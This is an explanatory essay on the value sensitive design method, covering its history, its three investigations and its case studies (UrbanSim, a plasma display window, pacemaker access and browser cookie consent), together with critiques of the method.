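# Value sensitive design's three-part method: conceptual, empirical and technical investigations

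## What the method is and where it came from

Value sensitive design is a method for designing technology that takes account of what matters to the people it affects. It took shape in research on computer systems in the 1990s, and its founding account is a 2006 book chapter by Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning of the University of Washington. A design team that follows the method reasons about whom a system will affect and which of their values are at stake, finds out what those people think and do, and examines what the technology makes easy or hard. This work starts early in a project and continues to the end, and findings in one part can lead the team to revise the others.

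Software designers already had a standard for judging a system from the user's side, which was usability. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006), Friedman, Kahn and Borning use the word for the qualities that make a system work in a functional sense, such as ease of learning, ease of use, consistency and good recovery from errors. They borrow an example from the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen, in which a computer checks unemployment benefit claims for fraud by asking each applicant many personal questions and looking for inconsistencies in the answers. If the questions were clear and hardly anyone got stuck, the system would score well in a usability test, but some people would still find it unacceptable because it invades applicants' privacy. A better usability test would not help, because it would still measure how smoothly people get through the questions, while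 the complaint is about asking them at all.

Ease of use and ethical values do not always conflict like this. A June 2003 draft of the chapter, Friedman, Kahn and Borning's *Value Sensitive Design: Theory and Methods*, lists four ways they can relate. An interface that people can adapt to themselves may be both easy to use and good for their autonomy. A surveillance system can be easy to use at the expense of privacy. A web browser that makes the user accept or decline every cookie (a small file that a website stores on the user's computer) supports informed consent but is so annoying that hardly anyone could work with it. A national election on voting computers is fair only if every citizen of voting age can use the machine. The manuscript of the 2006 chapter omits the list, which is a pity, because the voting example is a useful corrective for designers who have started to see usability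 as opposed to ethics.

### From a 1992 paper to a 2006 chapter

In *Value Sensitive Design*, their book on the method, Friedman and Hendry (2019) trace its three parts to Friedman and Kahn's 1992 paper "Human Agency and Responsible Computing". That paper analysed what agency is, in humans and in machines, and what follows for moral responsibility and for the technical features of computer systems. It contained the conceptual part of the method and some of the technical part, but only proposed the empirical part, closing with a call for empirical work on people's moral psychology.

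The name came four years later, as the title of a 1996 article by Friedman in the magazine *Interactions*. At first it was a loose label for projects whose authors shared a concern with values and often little else. Two workshops funded by the US National Science Foundation turned it into a research programme. Five people met in Washington, DC, in May 1999 to set an agenda, and nearly thirty, including philosophers, computer security researchers and cognitive scientists, met in Seattle in September 2000. Also in 1999, Friedman and Kahn joined Borning at the University of Washington, and the three set up a laboratory there. Around 2000 they decided not to specialise in any one value, technology or group of users because, as Friedman and Hendry explain, working on very different problems would expose blind spots in the method. The founding cases (a web browser, an office display and an urban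 planning simulation) therefore have little in common.

The three authors first described the method at length in a December 2002 technical report titled "Value Sensitive Design: Theory and Methods". The report has that title in the reference list of *Designing a Future Worth Wanting* (2022), a paper on virtue ethics in human–computer interaction, and the June 2003 draft has the same title. "Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems" is the title of the 2006 chapter, so a citation that pairs it with the year 2002 is wrong. The mistake is easy to make because the laboratory's own catalogue, *All publications, sorted by year*, doesn't list the 2002 report. The chapter appeared in a volume on management information systems edited by Ping Zhang and Dennis Galletta. Himma and Tavani reprinted it in 2008 in *The Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics*, which introduced it to philosophers,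 and it was reprinted in a third volume in 2013.

The text changed less than the title between the 2003 draft and the chapter. The opening is no longer aimed specifically at specialists in human–computer interaction, and a table of values that often matter in system design grew from twelve entries to thirteen when courtesy was added. A later change in wording is more significant. In 2006 the authors promised to account for human values in a "principled and comprehensive" way. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, write "principled and systematic" instead and adopt the motto "progress, not perfection". The laboratory's current description, *About VSD*, keeps both phrases. The new wording is a more modest and believable promise because a team can be systematic without covering everything.

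### What counts as a value

In their 2006 chapter, Friedman and colleagues defined a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". They distinguished this from economic value, such as the two thousand dollars a computer might be worth, and gave deliberately varied examples: friendship, morning tea, good science, nice manners and clean air. Older research traditions had focused on a narrower range of values. Computer-supported cooperative work, the study of how people collaborate through software, had concentrated on cooperation, and participatory design, in which future users take part in the design, on participation and democracy. Friedman and colleagues wanted to include every value, even a person's taste in screen colours, but to give most weight to those that bear on fairness, justice, human welfare and virtue.

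By 2017 that weighting was part of the definition. Friedman and colleagues still start from whatever people find important, but they add the phrase "with a focus on ethics and morality", and the 2019 book has the same definition. The revision excludes nothing, so morning tea still counts as a value, but a team would have to justify spending its time on it. Neither version specifies where the focus ends, so each project team has to judge that for itself.

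The definition has a gap, which the chapter acknowledges but does not close. What people consider important is a fact about those people, and the chapter repeats the philosopher G. E. Moore's warning that facts alone do not yield values. If a survey found that most employees accept cameras at work, it would not follow that their employer ought to install them. To reach that conclusion, a team needs some ethical reasoning of its own, because the method does not include an ethical theory. Friedman and Hendry defend this as a deliberate choice, on the grounds that philosophers have not settled whether ethics rests on welfare, on duties and rights, or on virtue, and are unlikely to do so soon, while technology continues to be developed. A team may bring in a theory, as Aimee van Wynsberghe did when she applied care ethics, which centres on the caring relationship, to robots in health care. Because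 the method leaves the choice of theory open, two teams could follow it faithfully and reach opposite conclusions about the same camera.

Friedman and colleagues make the contested claim that people everywhere hold certain values, though these take different forms in different cultures. They present this as an empirical claim based on psychology and anthropology, and they limit it to some values, since others clearly belong to one culture. Privacy is their example of a shared value. Inuit families living in an igloo have no separate rooms, but they have conventions that secure some privacy. A team will find more agreement between cultures if it describes a value abstractly than if it describes it in terms of particular acts. Designers therefore need to work at both levels, because privacy may be a sound goal in two countries even if a wall or a password is the right way to provide it in only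 one of them.

### How technology and values interact

Any method of this kind needs a view on whether values are in the technology, and Friedman and colleagues call theirs interactional. They hold that the features of a design make some uses easier and others harder, and that what happens then depends on the users' goals. They reject both the view that designers build values into a device that take effect whoever uses it, and the view that a device is neutral and society decides what it does.

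Their example is a screwdriver, which is good for turning screws. It can also serve as a poker, a pry bar or a tool for digging up weeds, but it works poorly as a ladle or a pillow. Its designers did not decide that it would dig up weeds, and social pressure cannot turn it into a pillow. The software counterpart is an online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail to the whole organisation. It readily supports accountability, because colleagues can see how each person spends the day, but it makes privacy difficult. Staff could still protect their privacy by entering vague appointments or leaving some out, but they would be working against the design. A calendar that showed only "busy" or "free" would spare them the effort.

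How people use a product also affects its design. People try the product, and its makers see what happens, change it, and release it to be tried again, as with updates to word processors and browsers. Friedman and colleagues make the general point that people shape their tools, which then shape human experience and society.

Others in the field word this less carefully. The 2017 survey quotes, with apparent approval, a list by the Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven of claims that value sensitive design shares with neighbouring approaches, including that values can be "embedded in technology". Taken literally, this is the view that the 2006 chapter rejects. It can also mean that design choices favour some values over others, which everyone involved accepts. Only this looser reading fits the rest of the method, because a team would have no need to speak to the staff if values lay wholly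 inside the calendar, and no reason to redesign the calendar if they lay wholly in society.

### The three investigations

A **conceptual investigation** asks who the technology affects, which values are at stake, what those values mean, and what to do when they conflict. Its material is ideas and arguments, and a team can do much of it at a desk with the philosophical literature. It covers two kinds of people. A direct stakeholder is a person or organisation that interacts with the system or its output, and an indirect stakeholder is anyone else whom the use of the system affects. Computerised medical records show why the distinction earns its place. Designers of these systems have often thought about the insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses who work with the records, and too little about the privacy of the patients whose illnesses the records describe. (A patient who logs in to read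 her own file is a direct stakeholder too, since one person can be both.)

In an **empirical investigation**, a team studies how people understand the values in question, how they rank them when those values conflict, and whether they act as they say they do. The team looks at the individuals, groups and organisations around the technology. Organisations are included because a company's training, rewards and economic incentives affect whether its designers attend to values. The team can use any social science method, from interviews and surveys to experiments and heart-rate measurements. Teams also use empirical work to check whether a finished design has succeeded.

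A **technical investigation** examines which values a technology supports and which it hinders. The team can study the mechanisms of an existing system or build a system to support values identified in the conceptual work. As an example of the second kind, Friedman and colleagues describe a notification service for people who work together online. Its designer made one person's wish for privacy override the group's wish to know what that person was doing.

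Technical and empirical work are easy to confuse because both can involve running a system and recording what happens. Technical work studies the technology, while empirical work studies the people it affects. For example, some office video systems that keep colleagues aware of one another show a blurred picture of each room, while others show clearly who is there and what they are doing. Measuring how much each picture reveals is technical work, and the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone minds. Finding out whether the people in the rooms mind, or turn the camera to the wall, is empirical work, and the answer could change even if the camera stays the same. A team might do both in one afternoon with the same equipment, but it would still need to keep the results apart, because it can't tell from a complaint alone what is wrong with the picture, or assume that staff object because the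 picture is revealing.

### Where a project starts, and in what order it goes

The founding chapter compares the method to an oil painting by Monet or Cézanne, in which the painter lays down each layer in response to the layers beneath. The chapter presents the three investigations separately only because they are easier to explain that way. Friedman and Hendry explicitly decline to prescribe a sequence, and they list the three in a different order from the 2006 text. Teams that need a fixed procedure can add one, as Sarah Spiekermann did when she fitted elements of the method into the waterfall model, a way of developing software in set stages.

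The starting point is also open. A project may begin from a value, a technology or a context of use, and the chapter recommends choosing whichever is most central to the team's work. The browser project began from the value of informed consent. The urban simulation, UrbanSim, began from a technology and the planning process it was meant to serve, and questions of value came up as soon as the researchers considered the two together. Still, the chapter's practical advice is to identify stakeholders, harms and values before interviewing anyone, and each of the founding cases includes an initial conceptual investigation. A newcomer who starts with a conceptual investigation therefore follows the authors' own practice, as long as the first analysis stays open to correction.

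Mok and Hyysalo used all three investigations in a 2018 study, summarised by Friedman and Hendry, of whether solar panels could go on the roof of the Dipoli, a heritage building by Reima and Raili Pietilä on Aalto University's campus in Finland. Their conceptual investigation identified several values that were hard to reconcile, including the preservation of cultural heritage, the prestige of the campus, ecological modernisation and cost. For the empirical investigation, they reviewed the architecture and interviewed architects to develop design criteria, such as producing renewable energy without greenwashing. For the technical investigation, they put prototype panels on the roof. A panel's angle to the sun affects both its energy output and the building's silhouette, so adjusting it for one purpose worked against the other. The prototypes showed how far a design could serve both heritage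 and ecology, and led to a new concept, "subtle visibility", for an arrangement that preserves the roofscape and still produces a substantial amount of energy.

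## Conceptual investigation: stakeholders, values and conflicts

Mok and Hyysalo could judge their solar panels because they had already worked out which values were at stake. In the 2006 chapter, Friedman and colleagues break that work into five steps. A team lists the groups a technology affects, lists the benefits and harms for each group, works out which values these involve, defines the most important values, and looks for conflicts between them.

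An imaginary phone application, PhoneTracker, illustrates the steps. Czeskis and colleagues invented it for a 2010 study of software that lets parents monitor teenagers, and Friedman and Hendry reprint the accompanying story. A father, Paul, secretly installs PhoneTracker on the phone of his fourteen-year-old son, Ben, after a colleague tells him that parents who don't use such tools are negligent. Paul can then read Ben's messages and switch on the phone's microphone.

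### Listing the stakeholders

Paul and Ben are direct stakeholders. Ben's best friend, Jon, is an indirect stakeholder because Paul learns things about him that Jon's parents probably don't know. Jon's parents are indirect stakeholders too, and Paul wonders whether he should tell them. A team would then subdivide these groups, for instance into parents who monitor openly and parents who hide it.

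Friedman and Hendry define stakeholders by role, so one person can be more than one kind of stakeholder. A police officer whose patrol car has a video camera is a direct stakeholder on duty, but an indirect one if a colleague's camera records her on an evening walk. Researchers can therefore ask the same person to respond in different roles, as Czeskis and colleagues did when they asked parents to judge a monitoring application first as its users, and then as parents whose child had a friend with a monitored phone. Friedman and Hendry also suggest looking for people in roles the designers never intended, such as a trusted employee who becomes a thief.

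For some designs, the list of indirect stakeholders could include every human being. The chapter's rule of thumb is to give priority to indirect stakeholders whom the system affects strongly, and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues advise teams to list as many groups as they can before applying the rule, and to pay particular attention to strong effects that raise a moral issue. A long first list helps because important groups are not always obvious. For example, when Watkins and colleagues analysed a phone application for bus passengers, they identified the drivers as key indirect stakeholders.

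The rule does not help a team compare severe harm to thirty people with slight harm to a million. Friedman and Hendry concede that they have no principled framework for weighing such interests. They ask teams to give reasons for including or setting aside each group, which at least lets others dispute the choice.

### From harms to values

The team then writes down how the technology could help or hurt each group. Paul gains reassurance. Ben loses control over who reads his messages, and he loses faith in his father when he finds out. Parents who would rather not monitor their children come under pressure to do so. Some affected people, such as young children, may be unable to speak for themselves, so the chapter calls for representatives from the group or, failing that, advocates.

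Many designers do this step with personas, invented individuals who each represent a type of user. Friedman and colleagues use them too, but warn that personas encourage stereotypes, because an invented person needs a socially coherent set of attributes. They also let one persona belong to several stakeholder groups, whereas designers usually create one persona for each group.

Some harms map directly onto a value, as an invasion of privacy does. Other effects involve several values. If a new office display improves a worker's mood, the benefit concerns psychological welfare, but it may also concern creativity, productivity and physical health. These further benefits depend on mood actually affecting them, which the team has to check. The chapter's table of thirteen values is meant as a prompt for this step.

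| Value | Working definition in the 2006 chapter, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | Physical, material and psychological well-being |
| Ownership and property | A right to possess something, use it, manage it, earn income from it and bequeath it |
| Privacy | A right or claim to decide what information about oneself others may receive |
| Freedom from bias | Absence of systematic unfairness to individuals or groups |
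| Universal usability | Everyone can use information technology successfully |
| Trust | Expectations between people who can show good will, feel vulnerable and experience betrayal |
| Autonomy | Ability to decide, plan and act in ways one believes will serve one's goals |
| Informed consent | Agreement that a competent person gives freely and with understanding |
| Accountability | It is possible to trace actions to the person or institution responsible |
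| Courtesy | Politeness and consideration |
| Identity | People's understanding of who they are over time |
| Calmness | A peaceful and composed state of mind |
| Environmental sustainability | Meeting present needs without compromising future generations |

### Defining a value

A one-line definition of a value is rarely enough to design from. The chapter's model of a fuller definition is an account of online trust by Friedman, Kahn and Howe, who drew on the philosopher Annette Baier. They propose that people trust when others could harm them but they believe those others would not. To trust others, people have to judge what harm they might suffer, whether the others have the good will not to cause it, and whether a harm that does occur falls outside the trust relationship. For instance, a shopper who trusts an online shop may not feel betrayed when a courier loses the parcel.

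This definition explains what goes wrong between Paul and Ben. Everything Paul finds on the phone matches what Ben has told him, yet when Ben discovers the monitoring, he shouts that his father doesn't trust him. Under the definition, he is right, because Paul has stopped relying on Ben's good will and started checking. *Trust in Cyberspace*, a 1999 report from the US Computer Science and Telecommunications Board, applied the word to systems that perform as expected in areas such as correctness, security and reliability. By that standard, PhoneTracker would deserve trust if it never crashed and kept intruders out. A team that hadn't chosen between the definitions could report that its product supports trust while referring to the wrong kind.

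The chapter uses "accountability" in two ways. In its table, the word means that an action can be traced to whoever was responsible, while in its account of UrbanSim, the urban planning simulation, it means that citizens can check the simulation and judge how far to believe it. Both meanings are reasonable, but a survey that only asked people how much they cared about accountability would mix them up.

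### Conflicts as limits on the design

The chapter recommends treating most conflicts between values as "constraints on the design space", meaning that each value rules out some designs. Paul's concern for safety rules out a phone that is no help in an emergency, and Ben's concern for privacy rules out secret listening. The team can then consider designs other than installing PhoneTracker or leaving it out. A phone that revealed Ben's location only after he had missed several calls, and then told him it had done so, might satisfy both concerns. If no such design exists, the chapter recommends a good deal of discussion among the stakeholders.

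Friedman and Hendry attach some importance to vocabulary. Researchers in the field first spoke of trade-offs, then of value conflicts, and now mostly of value tensions, because a designer who expects a trade-off will look for one. A local network with no wireless access or internet connection can provide both privacy and security, which are often treated as opposites. However, it is also harder to reach, which creates a new tension.

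If a team misses a tension between values, users may settle it themselves. At one newspaper, a new computer system let editors open reporters' unfinished drafts without asking. When the reporters found out, some began hiding their drafts in files with obscure names.

Friedman and Hendry recommend two general strategies for handling value conflicts. The first is to look for a feature that people with opposed values can accept for different reasons. For example, a household that wants to save money and one that wants to save energy might both accept a system that runs the dishwasher at off-peak times. The second is to pause when the team can't find a satisfactory solution, and wait for better ideas or for circumstances to change.

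### UrbanSim

UrbanSim is the founding case with the widest disagreement among stakeholders. Paul Waddell, Alan Borning and their colleagues built it to predict how a city region would develop over twenty years or more under different packages of policies and investments, such as a new rail line or a boundary on urban growth. Stakeholders in those decisions care about, among other things, affordable housing, open space, property rights, room for business, short commutes, freight and minimal government intervention, and no simulation could promote all of these at once.

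The team therefore separated the values it would build in from the values it would leave to the stakeholders. It committed itself to three explicitly supported values:

- **Fairness:** the simulation should not discriminate unfairly against any group, or favour one mode of transport or policy over another.
- **Accountability:** people should be able to confirm that the simulation reflects their values, judge its validity and decide how much confidence to place in its output.
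- **Democracy:** the simulation should support public decision-making, which the team took to mean that it should not favour or rule out any set of stakeholder values in advance.

The designers also had their own values, which leaned towards protecting the environment. They held periodic design reviews to make sure the project still treated other concerns, such as economic development, even-handedly.

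Stakeholder values enter UrbanSim through indicators, which are measures taken from the simulation's results. The web interface groups them into economic, environmental and social categories, with narrower categories below. Someone who cares about open space can look up how many acres of rural land become urban each year. Other indicators show the split between car and public transport, or how far poverty is concentrated in particular areas. Users choose the indicators that relate to their own values and use them to compare policies.

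This arrangement affected the simulation's technical design. Some stakeholders wanted walkable neighbourhoods. A simulation designed only for cars can divide the region into large areas, but a walk to the shops may begin and end inside one of them, so the team needed a finer spatial grid to model walking. The extra work served two of the explicitly supported values: fairness, because leaving out walking would have favoured other modes of transport, and democracy, because it would have left many people's question about walkability unanswered.

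To support accountability, the team simulated recognisable actors (households, businesses and property developers) rather than using more abstract techniques, and published the source code. It also started the model with 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield in Oregon, ran it to 1994 and compared the result with what had happened. Predicted and actual job distributions had a correlation of 0.917, measured over a radius of one 150-metre grid cell.

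Even so, a stakeholder value can influence the comparison only if someone can turn it into an indicator. Commuting time is easy to measure in a simulated city, but minimal government intervention is much harder. The team made the software modular and stored its results in a database so that it could add indicators quickly. This reduces the problem, but the team still decides what to measure.

### Value dams and flows

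UrbanSim could leave the final choice to its users, but most design teams have to settle on one set of features. Miller and colleagues introduced a technique for this in 2007, when they designed a shared store of code and technical knowledge for a large software company. Its engineers cared about reputation, privacy and awareness of one another's work, and a feature that served one of these could harm another. The technique, value dams and flows, has four steps:

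1. Describe each option concretely and ask stakeholders about it. Friedman and Hendry's example is to have people rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement with a statement that they would be less inclined to trust an anonymous reply.
2. Set a threshold for strong objections. The 2017 survey gives 7 to 10 per cent of stakeholders as the working figure and calls the right level an open question.
3. Remove every option that reaches the threshold. These are the dams.
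4. Among the options that remain, favour those that many people want. These are the flows.

The options can be policies as well as features. Miller and colleagues considered both anonymous posting and whether managers should reward contributors in annual reviews.

A study of pacemakers and implanted defibrillators gives a numerical example of the technique. Many of these devices communicate wirelessly, and security researchers have shown that attackers can break into them. A password known only to the patient's cardiologist would keep attackers out, but it could also keep out an emergency doctor. In *CPS* (short for "cyber-physical systems"), Denning, Kramer and colleagues describe three workshops at which 24 medical providers, mostly doctors and nurses, judged six possible designs.

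| Design | Like | Dislike | Recommend | Recommend against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracelet engraved with a password | 29% | 46% | 21% | 33% |
| Central database that issues temporary passwords | 38% | 21% | 25% | 25% |
| Password tattoo visible under ultraviolet light | 17% | 54% | 13% | 50% |
| Wristband that blocks access until someone removes it | 58% | 17% | 46% | 13% |
| Equipment that staff must hold against the patient's body | 38% | 25% | 38% | 21% |
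| Implant that detects an emergency and opens access | 38% | 42% | 33% | 38% |

Denning and colleagues used no fixed threshold. They required strong approval to call a design well liked but less disapproval to call one problematic, out of respect for stakeholders in the minority. On that basis they suggested avoiding the tattoo, the emergency-detecting implant and the bracelet. Of the other three, the wristband was the clear favourite. The implant shows why the dams are considered first. As many providers liked it as liked the database or the contact equipment, so a team that counted only approval would have kept it.

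If a recommendation against a design counts as a strong objection, the usual threshold of 7 to 10 per cent would have removed all six designs, including the wristband, which three of the 24 providers opposed. In a group this small, two or three people can veto any design. The threshold determines how much a minority's objection counts, and the technique provides no basis for choosing it.

The result also depends on which group a team asks. In an earlier study of 13 patients, researchers had suggested offering a choice of the contact equipment, the wristband and the tattoo, but half of the providers would recommend against the tattoo, partly because blood or injury could hide it and staff would need a working ultraviolet lamp. Both groups liked the wristband best.

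### Ethics, lists and power

Dams and flows is a way of counting objections without assessing their merit, and some critics see the same fault in value sensitive design as a whole. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* summarises the argument by Manders-Huits and by Jacobs and Huldtgren that designers follow what stakeholders value without asking whether they ought to value it, and cannot justify trading one value for another. In UrbanSim, for example, a resident who wants poor families to be able to live anywhere and a resident who wants to keep them out could draw opposite conclusions from the same indicator of segregation. The UrbanSim team cannot rule out the second resident's values in advance because it is committed to democracy.

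Friedman and Hendry leave the choice of ethical theory to each project, but they reply that the method includes some checks. A team must consider everyone the technology significantly affects, including the poor families. Manders-Huits suggested adding an ethical theory. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes van Wynsberghe's version for care robots, which rests on attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. Designers adjust these to the setting, the task, the people and the type of robot. Such a theory gives a team a standard it can defend, but conflicts can also arise within it. For example, a robot might lift patients more competently than a tired nurse but respond to them less well. The critics' point still holds, so a team needs to state the ethical standard it is using, whether or not it adopts a full theory.

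Another criticism of the table of thirteen values is that a team with a ready-made list may find the values on it and stop listening for others. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reports the criticism that projects often apply existing lists instead of drawing values from stakeholders. Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche (2009) and Borning and Muller (2012) also thought that the method assumed too much agreement between cultures. Borning's criticism carries some weight because he was one of the method's three founding authors.

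Friedman and Hendry accept much of this. They agree that any list favours the values on it and the groups who hold them, and that theirs comes largely from two traditions in ethics, one based on duties and rights and the other on consequences. They defend the list on practical grounds, because human values received little attention or money in design projects in 2003 and naming some was meant to help establish their claim to both. Without a list, every team would also have to start from nothing. Friedman and Hendry have retreated from the 2006 chapter's position on universality. Their later position, which Cociancig and Heuer quote, is that the method "does not articulate a definitive answer". This makes little difference to a design team, which can ask its own stakeholders what they value. The list is most useful after the first interviews, as a check for values that nobody mentioned.

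The objection about power is harder to answer. Designers decide which stakeholders to include, choose the indicators and set the threshold for a value dam. Friedman and Hendry say that resolving value tensions is ultimately the designer's responsibility. The values a project explicitly supports may also come from its funder. Jacobs and Huldtgren, like Manders-Huits, argue that the method hides the practitioner's voice and that its claim to moral authority is therefore unearned.

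The main reply has been to have researchers disclose their position. Following a suggestion by Borning and Muller, the 2017 survey recommends that researchers describe their background and perspective. It gives the example of a project on the aftermath of the Rwandan genocide, in which the North American researchers explained who they were, who their Rwandan partners were and what each group contributed. The survey also warns that low-ranking employees may have little control over a system that affects them, and recommends that teams let them contribute with as little risk as possible. These measures make the designer's influence visible but do not transfer any of it to the stakeholders. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) include accounting for power among eight "grand challenges" for the field, so the method's developers regard the problem as unsolved.

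## Empirical and technical investigations, and how each revises the others

Conceptual work produces claims about people that may be false. When Peter Kahn, Batya Friedman and their colleagues planned the office display, one of the founding cases, they reasoned that a live picture of the plaza outside would benefit someone working in a windowless room, and that people crossing the plaza might not want to appear in the picture. They could not settle either point by reasoning alone.

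The choice of method depends on the question. Heart-rate readings can show whether a worker is calming down, but not whether she thinks the camera is fair to the people outside. Interviews reveal more about people's reasons than a survey does, but a survey can reach hundreds of people rather than a few. Friedman and colleagues therefore encourage teams to combine several methods.

### Interviewing people about values

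For interviews, the 2006 chapter recommends a semi-structured format, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up unexpected answers. The simplest follow-up is "Why?", and it is often worth asking twice. In the chapter's example, an older person dislikes a video system that would let her family monitor her home. When the interviewer asks why, she says she doesn't mind her family knowing that she has visitors, since then they won't worry that she is alone, but she doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. This answer reveals a conflict between the family's wish to know that she is well and her wish to control what they learn. The interviewer asks why again, and she says that she might have a new friend and that it's not their business. The team can now consider a system that reports a visit without showing the visitor, an option it would probably have missed if it had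 recorded only that she disliked the cameras.

The chapter also advises interviewers to ask about concrete cases as well as asking directly about the value. A question such as "What is privacy?" lets people define the subject in their own terms, but they often have ideas about a value that they can't put into words on request. An interviewer can draw out these ideas by asking about a hypothetical situation, an everyday event or something the person has just done. To choose good cases, the team needs a definition of the value from its conceptual work. If informed consent requires understanding, for example, the interviewer can ask someone who has just clicked "accept" what she thinks will happen next.

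This advice is useful but limited. *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (Kegalle, Salim and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier criticism of the method, including a complaint by Le Dantec and colleagues that it gives little guidance on empirical work. Le Dantec and colleagues proposed doing the empirical work first, so that values would emerge from practice and not from a list. Their complaint is fair to the 2006 chapter, whose practical suggestions cover interviews but not surveys or sampling. The 2017 survey by Friedman and colleagues fills part of this gap with further methods, including one for coding interview answers. However, a team that starts with interviews and has no working definition of privacy may not recognise the value when someone describes it in other words.

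### Room with a View

For the office display study, "Room with a View", the researchers mounted a high-definition camera on a university building overlooking a plaza with a fountain. In an office below the camera, they covered the window with a 50-inch plasma screen that showed almost exactly the same view, live. Kahn, Friedman and colleagues (2008), in *A Plasma Display Window?*, compared three groups of 30 people in that office. One group had the real window, another had the screen, and the third had a blank wall, created by drawing a curtain over the window.

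According to the Center for Health Design's (2015) summary of the study, undergraduates did four tasks, such as proofreading and thinking of unusual uses for a tin can, with a five-minute wait before the first and after the last. Before each task or wait, a researcher gave instructions, which raised the participant's heart rate slightly. The team then measured how quickly it fell during the first minute, while a camera recorded where the participant was looking, second by second. The researchers also scored the tasks and interviewed each participant at the end.

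The 2006 chapter reports only early trends from this experiment. People looked at the screen as often as at the real window, but when they looked for 30 seconds or more, the window did more to calm them. These trends suggested that a screen might be better than nothing but worse than a window. Kahn told Medical Xpress (2008) that he had expected the screen to come between the window and the blank wall.

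The final results were worse for the screen. Heart rates fell faster with the real window than with the blank wall, but the screen was no better than the wall. People looked at the screen as often as at the window, but for less time. The longer they looked at the window, the faster their heart rates tended to fall, which was not true of the screen. The finished experiment therefore doesn't support the chapter's suggestion that these displays "may provide physiological benefits", and the 2008 paper is the better source to cite for this case. Neither the paper's abstract nor the Center for Health Design's summary reports an effect on how well people did the tasks.

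The researchers could not assign people to the three groups fully at random because the screen was hard to install and remove, so they ran all the screen sessions in the first five weeks and all the window sessions in the last five. The real window also let in daylight, which may have helped people recover, although variations in the amount of light made no significant difference. Daylight doesn't affect the comparison between the screen and the blank wall, which is the comparison that matters for an office with no window. With 30 people in each group, though, the study could have missed a small benefit.

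It is not clear why the screen failed. The British Psychological Society's magazine, The Psychologist, mentions technical explanations, such as visible pixels and the lack of parallax (the way near objects shift against distant ones when a viewer moves). According to the magazine, the researchers thought it more likely that the participants knew the view wasn't real. If they were right, a sharper screen would not help.

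### The people in the picture

The early conceptual work had identified the people in the plaza as indirect stakeholders, so the researchers studied them too. The 2006 chapter describes a survey of 750 passers-by and interviews with 30 more. *The Watcher and the Watched* (Friedman, Kahn and colleagues, 2006) gives the full results and adds 90 interviews with people in the office, 30 in each of the three conditions.

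The researchers told survey participants that a camera was showing the fountain area live on a screen in someone's office, and that faces were recognisable. Before mentioning privacy, they asked people how they felt about this and gave them positive, neutral and negative words to circle. Women objected more than men to every version of the display.

| Survey response | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
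| Surprised to learn of the display | 61% | 43% |
| It violates my privacy | 17% | 27% |
| I find it troubling | 17% | 31% |
| Not all right in an office with a window in the same building | 19% | 28% |
| Not all right in an apartment half a mile away | 37% | 59% |
| Not all right in an apartment in Tokyo | 35% | 57% |
| Not all right in millions of homes worldwide | 33% | 54% |

The level of concern depends heavily on the question. Only 22 per cent of participants called the display a violation of privacy, but 55 per cent objected to at least one of the seven places the researchers suggested for the screen. Quoting only one of these figures could make the public look either relaxed or worried. The University of Washington's *When it comes to privacy gender matters* (2006) mentions a similar pattern in a follow-up study in Stockholm.

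The interviews helped to explain a strange result in the survey. Among people whose answers varied with the location of the screen, 80 per cent objected to a screen in a single apartment nearby, but only 66 per cent objected to screens in thousands of homes in the same city, even though more people would be watching. Some interviewees thought that a large audience made them safer, because someone might see an accident and send help, while a lone viewer down the road could be a stalker.

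The researchers also compared people watching the screen with people being watched in the plaza. Of the 15 men interviewed in front of the screen, at most one objected for each of the seven locations. Among the 15 men interviewed in the plaza, between 13 and 40 per cent objected, depending on the location. Women's answers differed little between the two settings: 27 to 53 per cent objected in front of the screen and 29 to 57 per cent in the plaza. Friedman and colleagues suggest that women feel more vulnerable to harms such as stalking and keep those concerns in mind even when they are watching. The groups are small, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points.

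The men in the other two office groups had no screen, so the researchers asked them to imagine one. They objected about as often as the men in the plaza, and significantly more often than the men who had the screen. A team that had only described the display to the men would have overestimated how much they would mind it. Hypothetical questions are good for finding out how people reason about a value, but a poor substitute for letting them try the product.

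The researchers developed a coding manual from half of the interviews and then applied it to all of them, about 1,160 pages of transcripts. A second person recoded 24 interviews, and the two coders agreed closely, with kappa scores of 0.92 for people's judgements and 0.82 for their reasons (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). On average, people who objected appealed to informed consent 38 per cent of the time and to privacy 29 per cent, so many of them minded not knowing about the camera, or having no say in it, as much as the exposure itself. The survey results support this, since only 36 per cent of the 165 people who saw a violation of privacy said it would still be one if a large sign announced the camera.

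Friedman and colleagues admit that asking about privacy may have prompted some of the concern, so their figures could be an upper bound. Gammon, Zolyomi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching responsible engineering and design through value-sensitive design*, add that a sample from a university campus may overrepresent privileged people, and that answers would probably differ now that doorbell cameras are common.

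Together, the two sets of results change the project's initial conceptual analysis. The chapter had weighed the health, emotional well-being and creativity of office workers against the privacy of passers-by. Because the screen did not measurably reduce stress, a team now has less reason to ask passers-by to accept it. Some workers may still enjoy the view, but enjoyment is a weaker reason for the screen than better health.

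### One full cycle: browser cookies

Friedman and her colleagues, including the computer scientist Edward Felten, used both forms of technical investigation in the browser project. They retrospectively analyzed existing browsers and proactively designed a better one.

The project began with a conceptual investigation of informed consent. The team drew on the Belmont Report, an American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, and arrived at five criteria. Disclosure and comprehension make a person informed, and the other three make her agreement count as consent. (The chapter's manuscript mistakenly lists "comprehension" again in place of "competence", but then defines competence correctly.)

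| Criterion | What it requires | Illustration for a cookie |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Accurate information about the benefits and harms one might reasonably expect | The browser explains that an advertiser could use the cookie to follow the user between sites |
| Comprehension | The person interprets that information correctly | The user can say what will happen if she accepts |
| Voluntariness | Nobody controls or coerces the decision | A library site lets people search the catalogue even if they decline |
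| Competence | The person has the mental, emotional and physical capabilities to consent | A children's site does not ask a six-year-old to decide |
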